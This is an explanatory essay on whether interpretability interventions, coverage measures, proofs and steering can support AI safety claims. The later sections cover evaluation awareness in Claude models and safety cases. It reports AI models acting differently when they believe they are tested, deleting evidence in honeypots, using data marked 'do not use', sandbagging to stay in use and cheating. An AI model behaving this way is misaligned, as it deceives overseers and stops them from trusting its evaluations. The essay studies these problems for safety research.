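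An unexplained exception shows that the argument failed either at the first step, because the division put different kinds of input together, or at the second, because the researcher was wrong about how the mechanism treats them. The researcher could repair the argument by giving the exception its own class, but without an explanation, they can't tell which other inputs belong in it. Other classes may also contain exceptions of the same kind. Once the researcher knows that y is responsible, the boundary is clear, and anyone who can read the activations can check which side an input falls on.

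The choice of classes also affects how much a successful test shows. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) examines a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to zero after 112. The paper puts internal values in the same class when they lead to the same next result. This removes variation that doesn't affect the answer, but it also makes the test a weaker check on what happens inside the model. If the classes are broad enough, an explanation can pass while much of the computation goes unexamined.

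### Coverage in ordinary software

Programmers face the same problem and often measure how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes tested at the points where the program can branch, and path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that the tests follow.

Suppose a program takes a number n, replaces it with 0 if it is negative, and then returns 10/(n − 5). Testing it with −1 runs every statement, and adding a test with 1 covers every branch and path. Statement, branch and path coverage are then all 100%, but the program still fails on 5 because it divides by zero. The inputs 1 and 5 take the same path, yet the program does not treat them alike, so full coverage establishes the third step of the argument but not the second.

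*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that structural coverage measures how much of a program's behaviour the tests exercise, whether or not the output is correct. The paper contrasts this with mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately insert faults and count how many their tests detect. Researchers can similarly plant exceptions in a model to check whether a search finds them.

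High coverage can also be too easy to reach to be informative. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared tests written by language models under 40 combinations of model and prompt. Median line coverage was 100% for all 40, so it could not be used to rank them.

### Does activating more neurons find more faults?

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, which runs largely the same code on every input. What it has learned is in its weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes as a counterpart to statement coverage:

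neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The measure seemed to reveal gaps that ordinary testing would miss. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. But the result depends on the threshold t. In one six-neuron illustration, the same input gives coverage of 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

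Researchers soon proposed finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews several, including one that divides each neuron's range into sections and requires tests that reach every section. Another adapts a strict standard for ordinary software, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the assumption behind these measures, that test suites with higher coverage find more failures. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight image networks, using two methods that alter an image slightly to make the network fail, and added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the failures found in only 2 of 64 comparisons,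 and a negative correlation in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They conclude that maximising neuron coverage is a poor way to generate tests, but not that the measure is useless.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults earlier work credited to high coverage were more likely found by the adversarial search that accompanied it. Inputs that cause failures appeared throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, so reaching a new part of that space did not mean a test was closer to a failure.

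The results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied a range of coverage measures to five transformer-based models, including GPT-2. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise did. Most of the increase therefore came from the inputs being new rather than from the errors they caused. The measures reflected variety better, correctly tracking how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly they were spread over categories in 30 of 33.

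Even variety is hard to turn into a sound measure of coverage. One leading measure uses the variance of each neuron's outputs and how different neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with the values 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure's inventors had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the final score depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

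### Coverage of learned features

Recent proposals replace individual neurons with directions or features that correspond more closely to concepts. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed the 64 directions along which a model's activations varied most over 100 harmful prompts. They then measured how many of these directions a set of safety tests activated, how strongly and in what combinations. To see whether the measures could be inflated, they added irrelevant harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones. On average, neuron-level coverage rose by 21.56%, while the new measures rose by 0.76%.

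This is an improvement because a developer can no longer raise the score by adding irrelevant prompts. But the directions come from the 100 harmful prompts, so a kind of harm missing from those prompts may have no direction of its own. A test suite could then score well without covering that harm.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, started instead from the tens of thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. They ran ten common benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B and measured how strongly each feature was active compared with the average feature. Features for English football were among the best covered. The benchmarks missed 314 features, about 1% of the total, including some for legal concepts and for how an assistant talks about itself and its instructions. Not every missing feature is a gap, since another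 language model judged most of the features irrelevant to any given benchmark, but the list gives developers specific features to check.

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the method can find a gap only if the autoencoder has a feature for it. *Less is Enough* (2026) proves that a coverage measure of this kind is exact, but only because the paper defines coverage in terms of the autoencoder's own features. It does not show that those features include everything the model uses.

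Even with a perfect list of features, testing each one would not rule out failures. In the toy example, x and y are the only two features, and the input (3, 0.5) activates both, so one test gives 100% feature coverage, and ablating x works in that test. Dividing the range of y into sections and testing each would help, because a test with y above 2 would expose the failure. In a real model, though, the failure might depend on a combination of features. With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs, 41,664 triples and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations of active and inactive directions. Wei and colleagues include pairs in their measures, but a tester who stops there needs a reason, based on an understanding of the mechanism, to believe that larger combinations do not matter.

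### How understanding can shorten a proof

A proof can supply the missing second step. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The task has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run them all. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

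Running a model on every possible input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. But this took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model, and each additional number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. The attention head multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4 for each increase of one, so 50 gets about 12 times the weight of 48. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates.

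Because the head computes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a model handles a mixed input correctly if it handles certain simpler ones correctly. For example, they could cover 50, 10, 30, 20 by checking inputs such as 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20, which contain at most three different numbers. This is a coverage argument whose second step is a theorem. By also reusing intermediate results, they reduced the computation by a factor of about four million and still guaranteed 95.3% accuracy.

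They shortened the proof further by analysing parts of the model separately, but the guarantee became much weaker:

| Type of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Analyse parts separately, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Analyse parts separately, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls because Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything they left out. They compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of a model with whatever values do the most damage. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs unconfirmed, but the models get only about 13,000 wrong.

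Analysing parts separately weakens the guarantee because their worst cases may never occur together. Suppose one part adds y to the margin of the correct answer and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 for the first and −10 for the second, which guarantees only that the total is at least −10. The correction in the table moves the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. In this example it gives the exact total of 0, and in the real models it doubled the guarantee.

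Shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the model's mechanism, and among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely. A proved guarantee does not have the 5% chance of being wrong that a bound from random sampling has.

### How small errors ruin a guarantee

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was the accumulation of small unexplained errors. The strength of attention in their models depended almost entirely on the size of the number, and a very simple approximation captured this with little error. Approximating each of the underlying weight matrices separately also introduced only a small error each time. But they did not know how these errors combined, so they had to assume the most harmful combination. This made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which left the guarantee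 useless.

How a proof bounds a small error can matter as much as the error's size. One path through the models carried information directly from the last number to the output and had almost no effect on the answer. One proof guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3% with a careful bound on the error from approximating this path, but only 0.0003% with a cruder bound.

*BlockCert* (2025) applies a standard formula for how such errors grow. Suppose block i of a model adds an error of at most εᵢ, and each later block j can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most Lⱼ. For a model with n blocks,

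total error ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ

If each block introduces an error of 0.01 and no block enlarges the error it receives, the total error after 80 blocks is at most 0.8. If each block can double the error it receives, the upper limit is 10.23 after only ten blocks and about 10²² after 80. The true error might be tiny in both cases, because errors often cancel or fade, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason.

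*BlockCert* includes a computer-checked proof of its general theorem. For real language models, however, it explicitly claims no guarantee for all inputs. It could not prove useful limits on how much every block enlarges differences, so it assumed them, and it measured the individual errors on a sample of inputs.

A component that rarely affects the answer has little effect on an average, but a proof must assume its worst possible value unless someone can explain why it never reaches that value. Gross and colleagues suspect that there may often be no short explanation for why random errors stay small, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical cases.

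### Using proofs to compare explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of objects into one. With five objects there are 120 rearrangements and 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier studies had given different explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that unified them. They used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, and the proof was three times faster than running every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. They also cite Yip and colleagues (2024), who used an explanation of modular addition to bound a network's errors without checking every pair of numbers.

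Proving a guarantee from an explanation of a model is a more demanding test of that explanation than a successful edit, because a sound proof has to account for the unedited computation. Anything missing from the explanation makes the proof longer or the guarantee weaker.

It would be hard to use such a proof for refusal or honesty. The task "output the largest of four numbers" and its set of inputs both have exact mathematical definitions, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer. A researcher could prove something about a narrower property, such as the probability of a particular first word, but would need separate evidence that the property predicts the rest of the answer.

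### Circuits that hold throughout a region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) set out to prove that a circuit matches the full model. They used software that can verify a property of a neural network for every point in a continuous region. They joined a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used the software to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere near the chosen images.

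They compared these certified circuits with circuits that they had checked only on sampled images. The figures for robustness show how often a circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout the region:

| Images | Robust, sampled | Robust, certified | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
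| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The certified circuits needed only a few more components than the sampled ones, but they took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second. The sampled circuits had passed their own tests, so most had exceptions very close to inputs on which they worked.

Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the values that replace activations outside the circuit during patching. Circuits found by patching with zeros or averages held for every replacement value in a region only 33% to 63% of the time, while the certified circuits always did.

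Their third kind of guarantee concerns minimality, or whether a circuit contains anything unnecessary. Suppose a circuit has three components with the values b, a and a, where a and b are each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two a's cancel, so the output is always b. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, so a researcher who tests one at a time will conclude that all three are necessary, although removing both a's changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues proved that a simple search avoids this mistake if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also showed that certain combinations of their input and patching guarantees meet this condition.

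The networks were small image classifiers from a standard verification competition, and the circuits consisted of individual neurons or image filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

### Regions that contain only one prompt

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to GPT-2 in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They asked whether an attention head would keep attending most to the same token if the numbers representing the prompt changed slightly. They tested two heads that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated names, using 60 prompts that required completing a sentence with the right name. For the smallest changes, they could certify one head on all 60 prompts but the other on only one. Both heads had to pass for the pair to be certified, so the pair passed on only one prompt.

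A head without a certificate may still be safe but too hard to certify. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases, while a direct search found no failure in 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the calculation relied on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so those certificates are weaker than a strict proof.

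The size of the region is a greater limitation. The largest changes that Zhang and colleagues considered reached only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest replacement of one token by another. An image can change slightly and still be a valid image, but a prompt can't change by less than one token, so the original is the only point in each region that corresponds to a prompt. A certificate shows that the head's behaviour doesn't depend on exact numerical values, but it doesn't show what happens when a user changes a word.

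### What perfect erasure leaves behind

Some guarantees do apply to the activations of full-sized language models. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, edits activations so that no linear formula can predict a chosen concept from them better than a constant guess. It makes the average activation the same whether the concept is present or absent, and it changes the activations less than any other linear edit that achieves this. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the edit.

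Directional ablation along the difference of means has the same property at the layer where it is applied. If the two means differ by δ, removing everything along δ makes them equal. So this property can also be proved for an ordinary ablation, but the behaviour can still continue.

One reason is that the proof covers only linear formulas. Suppose one class of activations lies at 2 and −2 on a line, and the other at 1 and −1. Both classes have an average of 0, so the concept counts as erased, and no single cut-off separates them. But squaring the values gives 4 for the first class and 1 for the second, so a cut-off of 2.5 separates them. A language model can do something similar because its MLP layers are not linear. Two neurons, one responding to positive values and the other to negative ones, can together measure the distance from zero. Repeating the erasure after every layer removes whatever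 is linearly readable by then, but information in other forms can survive.

In the theorem, "better" means lower error on a convex measure, such as the cross-entropy that developers commonly use in training, not more correct guesses. With the same four points, a rule that assigns everything above 1.5 to the first class still gets three right, compared with two for a constant guess.

The guarantee also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose that average activations with and without a concept differ by (2, 0) for ordinary prompts and by (0, 2) for medical ones, and that medical prompts make up 5% of both groups. The overall difference is then (1.9, 0.1). Removing that direction makes the overall averages exactly equal, as the theorem guarantees, but for medical prompts, where the concept may matter most, the difference shrinks only from 2 to about 1.997.

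## Does steering a model not to notice tests show how it behaves in use?

Steering a model not to notice tests can show that its good behaviour in a test depends partly on recognising the test, but not how often it would misbehave in use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It undermines safety tests, because a model that behaves well when it notices a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Evaluators therefore steer the model away from noticing and run the test again. This is the clearest case so far of a developer using steering as evidence about safety. Cases where the steering fails are unusually hard to spot, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

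### The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report the company published with the model, gives a detailed early example. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked staged. When another AI system put it through a range of simulated situations, such remarks or refusals appeared in about 13% of transcripts. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tested an early version, found little deception but could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was part of the reason.

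Anthropic steered against 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on tests of misbehaviour over the course of training. Each of the other four vectors was the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Because each came from a single pair, accidental differences between the two prompts were not averaged out.

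The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting and apparently unobserved chance to misbehave. In one, a model that had been leaking company techniques to students could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. Two other tests covered research sabotage and financial crime.

| Test | Stated awareness, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
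| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 vectors significantly reduced stated awareness on the honeypots, though Anthropic shows the size of each drop only on a chart. Most produced misbehaviour rates of either zero or 1% to 5%. Ten random features applied at the same strength reduced stated awareness less and produced no misbehaviour. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on awareness but that the model had also genuinely improved.

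The comparison with Sonnet 4 is weaker on the honeypots than on the sabotage scenarios. If the 100 honeypots were a random sample, 8 failures would be consistent with a true rate of about 3.5% to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to steering. With almost every vector, it stopped saying it was being tested, and some vectors made it misbehave on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4. A result from one stage of training may therefore not hold for the next.

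Anthropic also steered the model during 50 longer simulated conversations. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of misconduct, mostly going along with harmful instructions. In one case, the model trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

### Why did misbehaviour increase?

The obvious explanation is that the model behaved worse because it no longer recognised the test. In the maintenance-window scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When a testing-related vector was suppressed, it deleted them. The unsteered model may therefore have refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so.

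But the steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual for this model when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. A vector could also combine awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic could not rule this out, but considers it less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels mention good or bad conduct.

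The random features are a useful control because they show that not every steering vector of that size causes misbehaviour. They are less convincing as evidence that the chosen vectors are specific to awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites a study by Read and colleagues in which unrelated vectors could match the effect of vectors designed to suppress awareness. It also cites evidence that the directions for suppressing awareness overlap with directions that represent the user's intent. If so, steering could make a malicious request look innocent to the model, which would then comply more often for a reason unrelated to tests.

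Anthropic also checked whether four of the features predicted what the model did without steering, using ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play some part in ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation.

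None of the steered rates is an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use. Anthropic adjusted the steering strength by hand to produce the largest visible effect without garbling the text, and it did not equalise the lengths of the four prompt-based vectors. The 8–9% is also the highest result from 14 attempts. Nobody knows which vector and strength come closest to making the model behave as it would in use.

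### A model whose normal behaviour is known

Evaluators can check the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built one in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*. They gave it a harmless habit of adding type hints to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. (Type hints are optional notes that say what kind of data a variable holds, such as a whole number.)

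They trained the model in two steps to imitate how such a habit might arise naturally. First, they trained it on documents that described it as a model that writes type hints only when tested, and that recognises a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. Then they used expert iteration, sampling many answers, keeping those with type hints in test settings, and training the model on them. The finished model wrote type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use.

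Steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and made it act as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues had computed the vector from the original model, before either step of training. A vector computed afterwards might have encoded the new habit of writing type hints during tests, and removing the hints with it would not have been evidence about awareness. The original model had not yet learned to link testing with type hints, so the earlier vector could not encode that link. It probably worked by changing an existing representation of testing that the habit had come to rely on.

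Because the normal behaviour is known, an evaluator can calculate how much of it steering restores:

share restored = (rate in tests − rate in steered tests) / (rate in tests − rate in ordinary use)

If a model writes type hints in 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary tasks, and steering lowers the rate in tests to 26%, then steering has closed 54 of the 60 percentage points between them, or 90%. Nobody can do this calculation for Sonnet 4.5, because it requires the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, which is what the evaluators want to find out.

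The experiment shows that the method can work, but a planted habit may be easier to remove than a natural one. This habit depended on an explicit cue and on a concept of testing that the researchers had taught the model. A model that learned by itself to behave well in tests might rely on many small signs, only some of which affect its behavior through the steered direction.

### Which kind of test does the model think it is in?

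A model may suspect that someone is testing whether it can do something, such as follow complicated instructions, or whether it will refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri found that these two suspicions go with very different behaviour. They collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they produced the most awareness of being tested. Another model sorted the answers by what Qwen3-32B wrote about being tested in its reasoning, and its labels agreed well with those of human graders.

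The model refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test, 43% when it mentioned a test of ability and 80% when it mentioned a test of safety. These figures mix different requests, and the most alarming requests might produce both more refusals and more suspicion. Averaging over requests instead, and including answers written under steering, Zhuang and Aranguri found these rates of compliance with the harmful requests:

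| Steering | Suspects a test of ability | Suspects a test of safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.2% | 32.1 points |
| Away from awareness | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.6 points |
| Towards awareness | 71.3% | 25.8% | 45.5 points |

Interventions that remove the same amount of test awareness can therefore have different effects on refusals. Suppose 40 of 100 answers mention a test, 20 a test of ability and 20 a test of safety, and steering turns half of the 40 into answers like those that mention no test. An evaluator would report 50% suppression whichever half changed. If the 20 about ability change, the expected number of refusals falls by 20 × (0.43 − 0.35), or 1.6. If the 20 about safety change, it falls by 20 × (0.80 − 0.35), or 9.

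Steering away from awareness did change the mix of tests the model mentioned. Among answers that mentioned a test, the share that did not specify what kind rose from 18.5% to 41.9%, while the shares that specified a test of ability or a test of safety both fell. This does not show that steering changed the model's suspicion in any given answer, because steering also changed which answers mentioned a test at all.

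Zhuang and Aranguri inserted short sentences about testing into reasoning that had not mentioned it, to see whether the suspicion of being tested affects the model's decision to comply. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between a sentence about testing ability and one about testing safety. However, they describe the direction of this effect in two opposite ways, so it is unclear which suspicion makes the model more compliant. The main results also come from one model and a small set of requests that looked unusually suspicious.

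### Noticing, mentioning and acting

Evaluation awareness involves at least three things that can vary separately: whether the model detects a test, whether it mentions the test, and whether it acts differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute's results for Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic included in the system card, show the difference between the first two. An early version of the model mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the Institute asked it to sort tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it had apparently become more likely to mention tests without getting better at detecting them.

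A model can also become less likely to mention tests while still detecting them. Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen's reasoning just before the sentence about testing and let the model continue. In 66% of cases, the same kind of suspicion reappeared, often in the next sentence. The suspicion came from the request and the earlier reasoning, so deleting the sentence did not remove it. Steering that makes such sentences less frequent may also leave the suspicion in place.

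Developers have therefore started to look for test awareness in models' activations. In April 2026, Anthropic published separate analyses for Claude Mythos Preview, one measuring unstated awareness and one suppressing it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of such findings, the model showed unstated awareness that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Steering against this awareness made the model more likely to cooperate with misuse but had a limited effect on deception, so the result depended on the type of misbehaviour, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

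In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour either. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, describes Apollo's tests of Muse Spark, a Meta model with the highest rate of stated awareness Apollo had seen. The model called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that it would stay in use. Suppressing awareness in such a model could in principle make its behaviour look better.

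### How common, or how harmful?

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was measuring how often awareness influences what a model does. An AI investigator examines a model's internals for each transcript of the automated behavioural audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Another model then scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects awareness to a concrete choice. In November, the LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compiled the share of transcripts at or above that level:

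- Claude Opus 5: 32%
- Claude Mythos 5.1: 35%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 36%
- Claude Mythos 5.2: 43%

The 29% for Mythos Preview is a different measure from these figures, because it counted transcripts where the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

In the same audit, Opus 5.5 achieved the best alignment scores of any model up to that point, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Awareness of being tested therefore appears to have influenced a choice in more than a third of the transcripts behind those scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model retains the company's assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and refers to its August risk report for the reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

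cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card offers almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Its wording also makes it hard to tell how common awareness is. The first criticism is the more serious, because the 43% on its own says very little about risk. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 transcripts, and awareness influenced a choice in 43 of the others. If the model would have behaved equally well in those 43 without awareness, its true rate of misbehaviour in these scenarios is 1%. If it would have misbehaved in all of them, the rate is 44%. Steering could narrow this range, at least roughly, which is why reporting how common awareness is cannot replace the older experiments.

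An easier experiment changes what the model is told instead of its activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a scenario in which models tend to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single scenario. The comparison also starts from a model that may already have suspected a test, so cheating in real use could be more common than 34%. But it is a direct estimate of an effect on behaviour, and it is large. The two models also show why awareness and its effect need separate measurements, since telling both of them the same thing changed the behaviour of only one.

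### The scenarios where suppression fails

Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 test scenarios as tests and behaves well in all 80. Steering removes the recognition in 60 of them, and the model then misbehaves in 3 of those 60. It also misbehaves in 1 of the 20 that it never recognised. The evaluator records 4 cases of misbehaviour in 100. The model still recognises the other 20 of the 80, and the evaluator counts all of these as good behaviour.

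If those 20 scenarios resemble the 60, the model would misbehave in about one more of them if it didn't recognize the test, and the total would be 5%. If it would misbehave in half of them, the total would be 14%. Suppressing recognition in more scenarios reduces this uncertainty only in proportion to the number left, and the remaining scenarios may still be atypical.

They are probably not typical. Sonnet 4.5 was especially likely to mention a test when a scenario was deliberately unusual or implausible, and *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the clearest cases in Mythos Preview came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those that hinted at a test. Such scenarios give a model strong reasons to suspect a test, so weakening one direction may not be enough to keep it from noticing. They also tend to have the highest stakes, as when a model learns that someone has stolen it. The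 evaluator may therefore lose information about the situations the test was designed to explore.

Anthropic argues that refusals based on suspicion will be rare in real use, where few situations look so contrived, and that a model that doubts a strange situation is safer than one that plays along. It also found no significant difference between Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests and in pilot use on most of the dimensions it studied. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on steering. But pilot use is mostly ordinary work, so it gives the model few chances to commit the kinds of misconduct that honeypots test for.

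Stronger steering might shrink the residue, but it garbles more answers, and a model may recover from it partway through an answer, as described earlier. More realistic scenarios avoid both problems, and Anthropic concluded that its own scenarios needed to be more realistic.

Silent recognition is harder to deal with because the model never mentions the test. If steering stops a model from mentioning tests but not from noticing them, stated awareness falls and behaviour stays good, just as they would if a well-behaved model had stopped noticing. In the financial-crime test of Sonnet 4.5, some vectors reduced stated awareness and misbehaviour stayed at zero, a result that could have either explanation.

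The type-hint experiment suggests a way to tell whether a steered model has stopped noticing tests or has only stopped mentioning them. A developer could train a copy of the model to show a similar harmless habit in tests, then steer it the same way in the same scenarios. If the habit persists where the copy no longer mentions a test, the copy is probably still noticing. If the habit disappears, good behaviour in that scenario is better evidence of how the model behaves in use, provided the extra training hasn't changed how the copy recognises tests.

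## How should a safety case treat the inputs an intervention misses?

Developers who rely on an intervention in a safety case should list its known exceptions as reasons to doubt the conclusion and answer them openly. They can show that an exception was not a real failure, narrow the claim to exclude such inputs, or accept the remaining risk and state its size. How many exceptions they can accept depends on what the intervention is for. An ablation that misses 1% of inputs may be good evidence about a mechanism and a useful safeguard, but it cannot show that a behaviour is absent.

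### The parts of a safety case

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Suppose a company wants to release a health chatbot that sometimes agrees with users' false beliefs, for example that antibiotics cure colds. Its engineers find a direction linked to agreement and ablate it. They then test 10,000 conversations in which a user states a false belief, and the chatbot avoids endorsing the belief in 9,900 of them. A very short safety case would have these parts:

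- Claim: the chatbot does not pose an unacceptable risk of confirming a dangerous false belief.
- Argument: ablation removes the cause of the agreement, and the test conversations resemble real ones, so the chatbot will rarely confirm a false belief in use.
- Evidence: the 99% success rate.
- Defeater: the 100 conversations in which the chatbot still agreed.

The 100 conversations raise doubts about whether a 1% failure rate is low enough and whether the argument is right. If ablation really removes the cause, the chatbot should not have agreed in those conversations. This second doubt matters even if 1% is acceptable on average, because until the company resolves it, nobody can predict which users will get the bad answers.

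### Three honest responses

The company can start by relabelling the 100 exceptions and a sample of the successes by hand. Suppose it finds that in 40 of the exceptions, the chatbot corrected the user so politely that the automatic grader labelled the correction as agreement. The sample of successes contains no grading errors, so 60 exceptions remain. The company has then explained away part of the defeater with evidence, which it could not have done merely by arguing that the 40 conversations were unusual.

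Of the remaining 60 exceptions, 50 come from the 500 conversations in languages other than English. The failure rate is 10% in those languages and about 0.1% in English. The company can narrow its claim to English, but it must then restrict the product too, for instance by declining health questions in other languages. Otherwise, Spanish speakers would still be using a chatbot that the safety case no longer covers. Because the company chose this limit after seeing the results, it needs to test the narrower claim on new conversations. Suppose it runs 10,000 more in English and 12 fail.

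If the company cannot explain those 12 failures, it has to count them as remaining risk. The observed failure rate is 0.12%, and the 95% upper limit is about 0.19%. If users state a false health belief 100,000 times a month, the company should expect about 120 failures a month and plan for as many as 190. Whoever approves the release has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, given how harmful a typical failure is and how often something else would prevent the harm.

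Each of the three responses gives an outsider something to check: the new labels, the limits on the product, or the stated risk. The company could also have raised its success rate without making the chatbot any safer, by deleting conversations where the intervention failed from the test set or by deciding afterwards that partial agreement counted as a success.

### How much confidence the argument deserves

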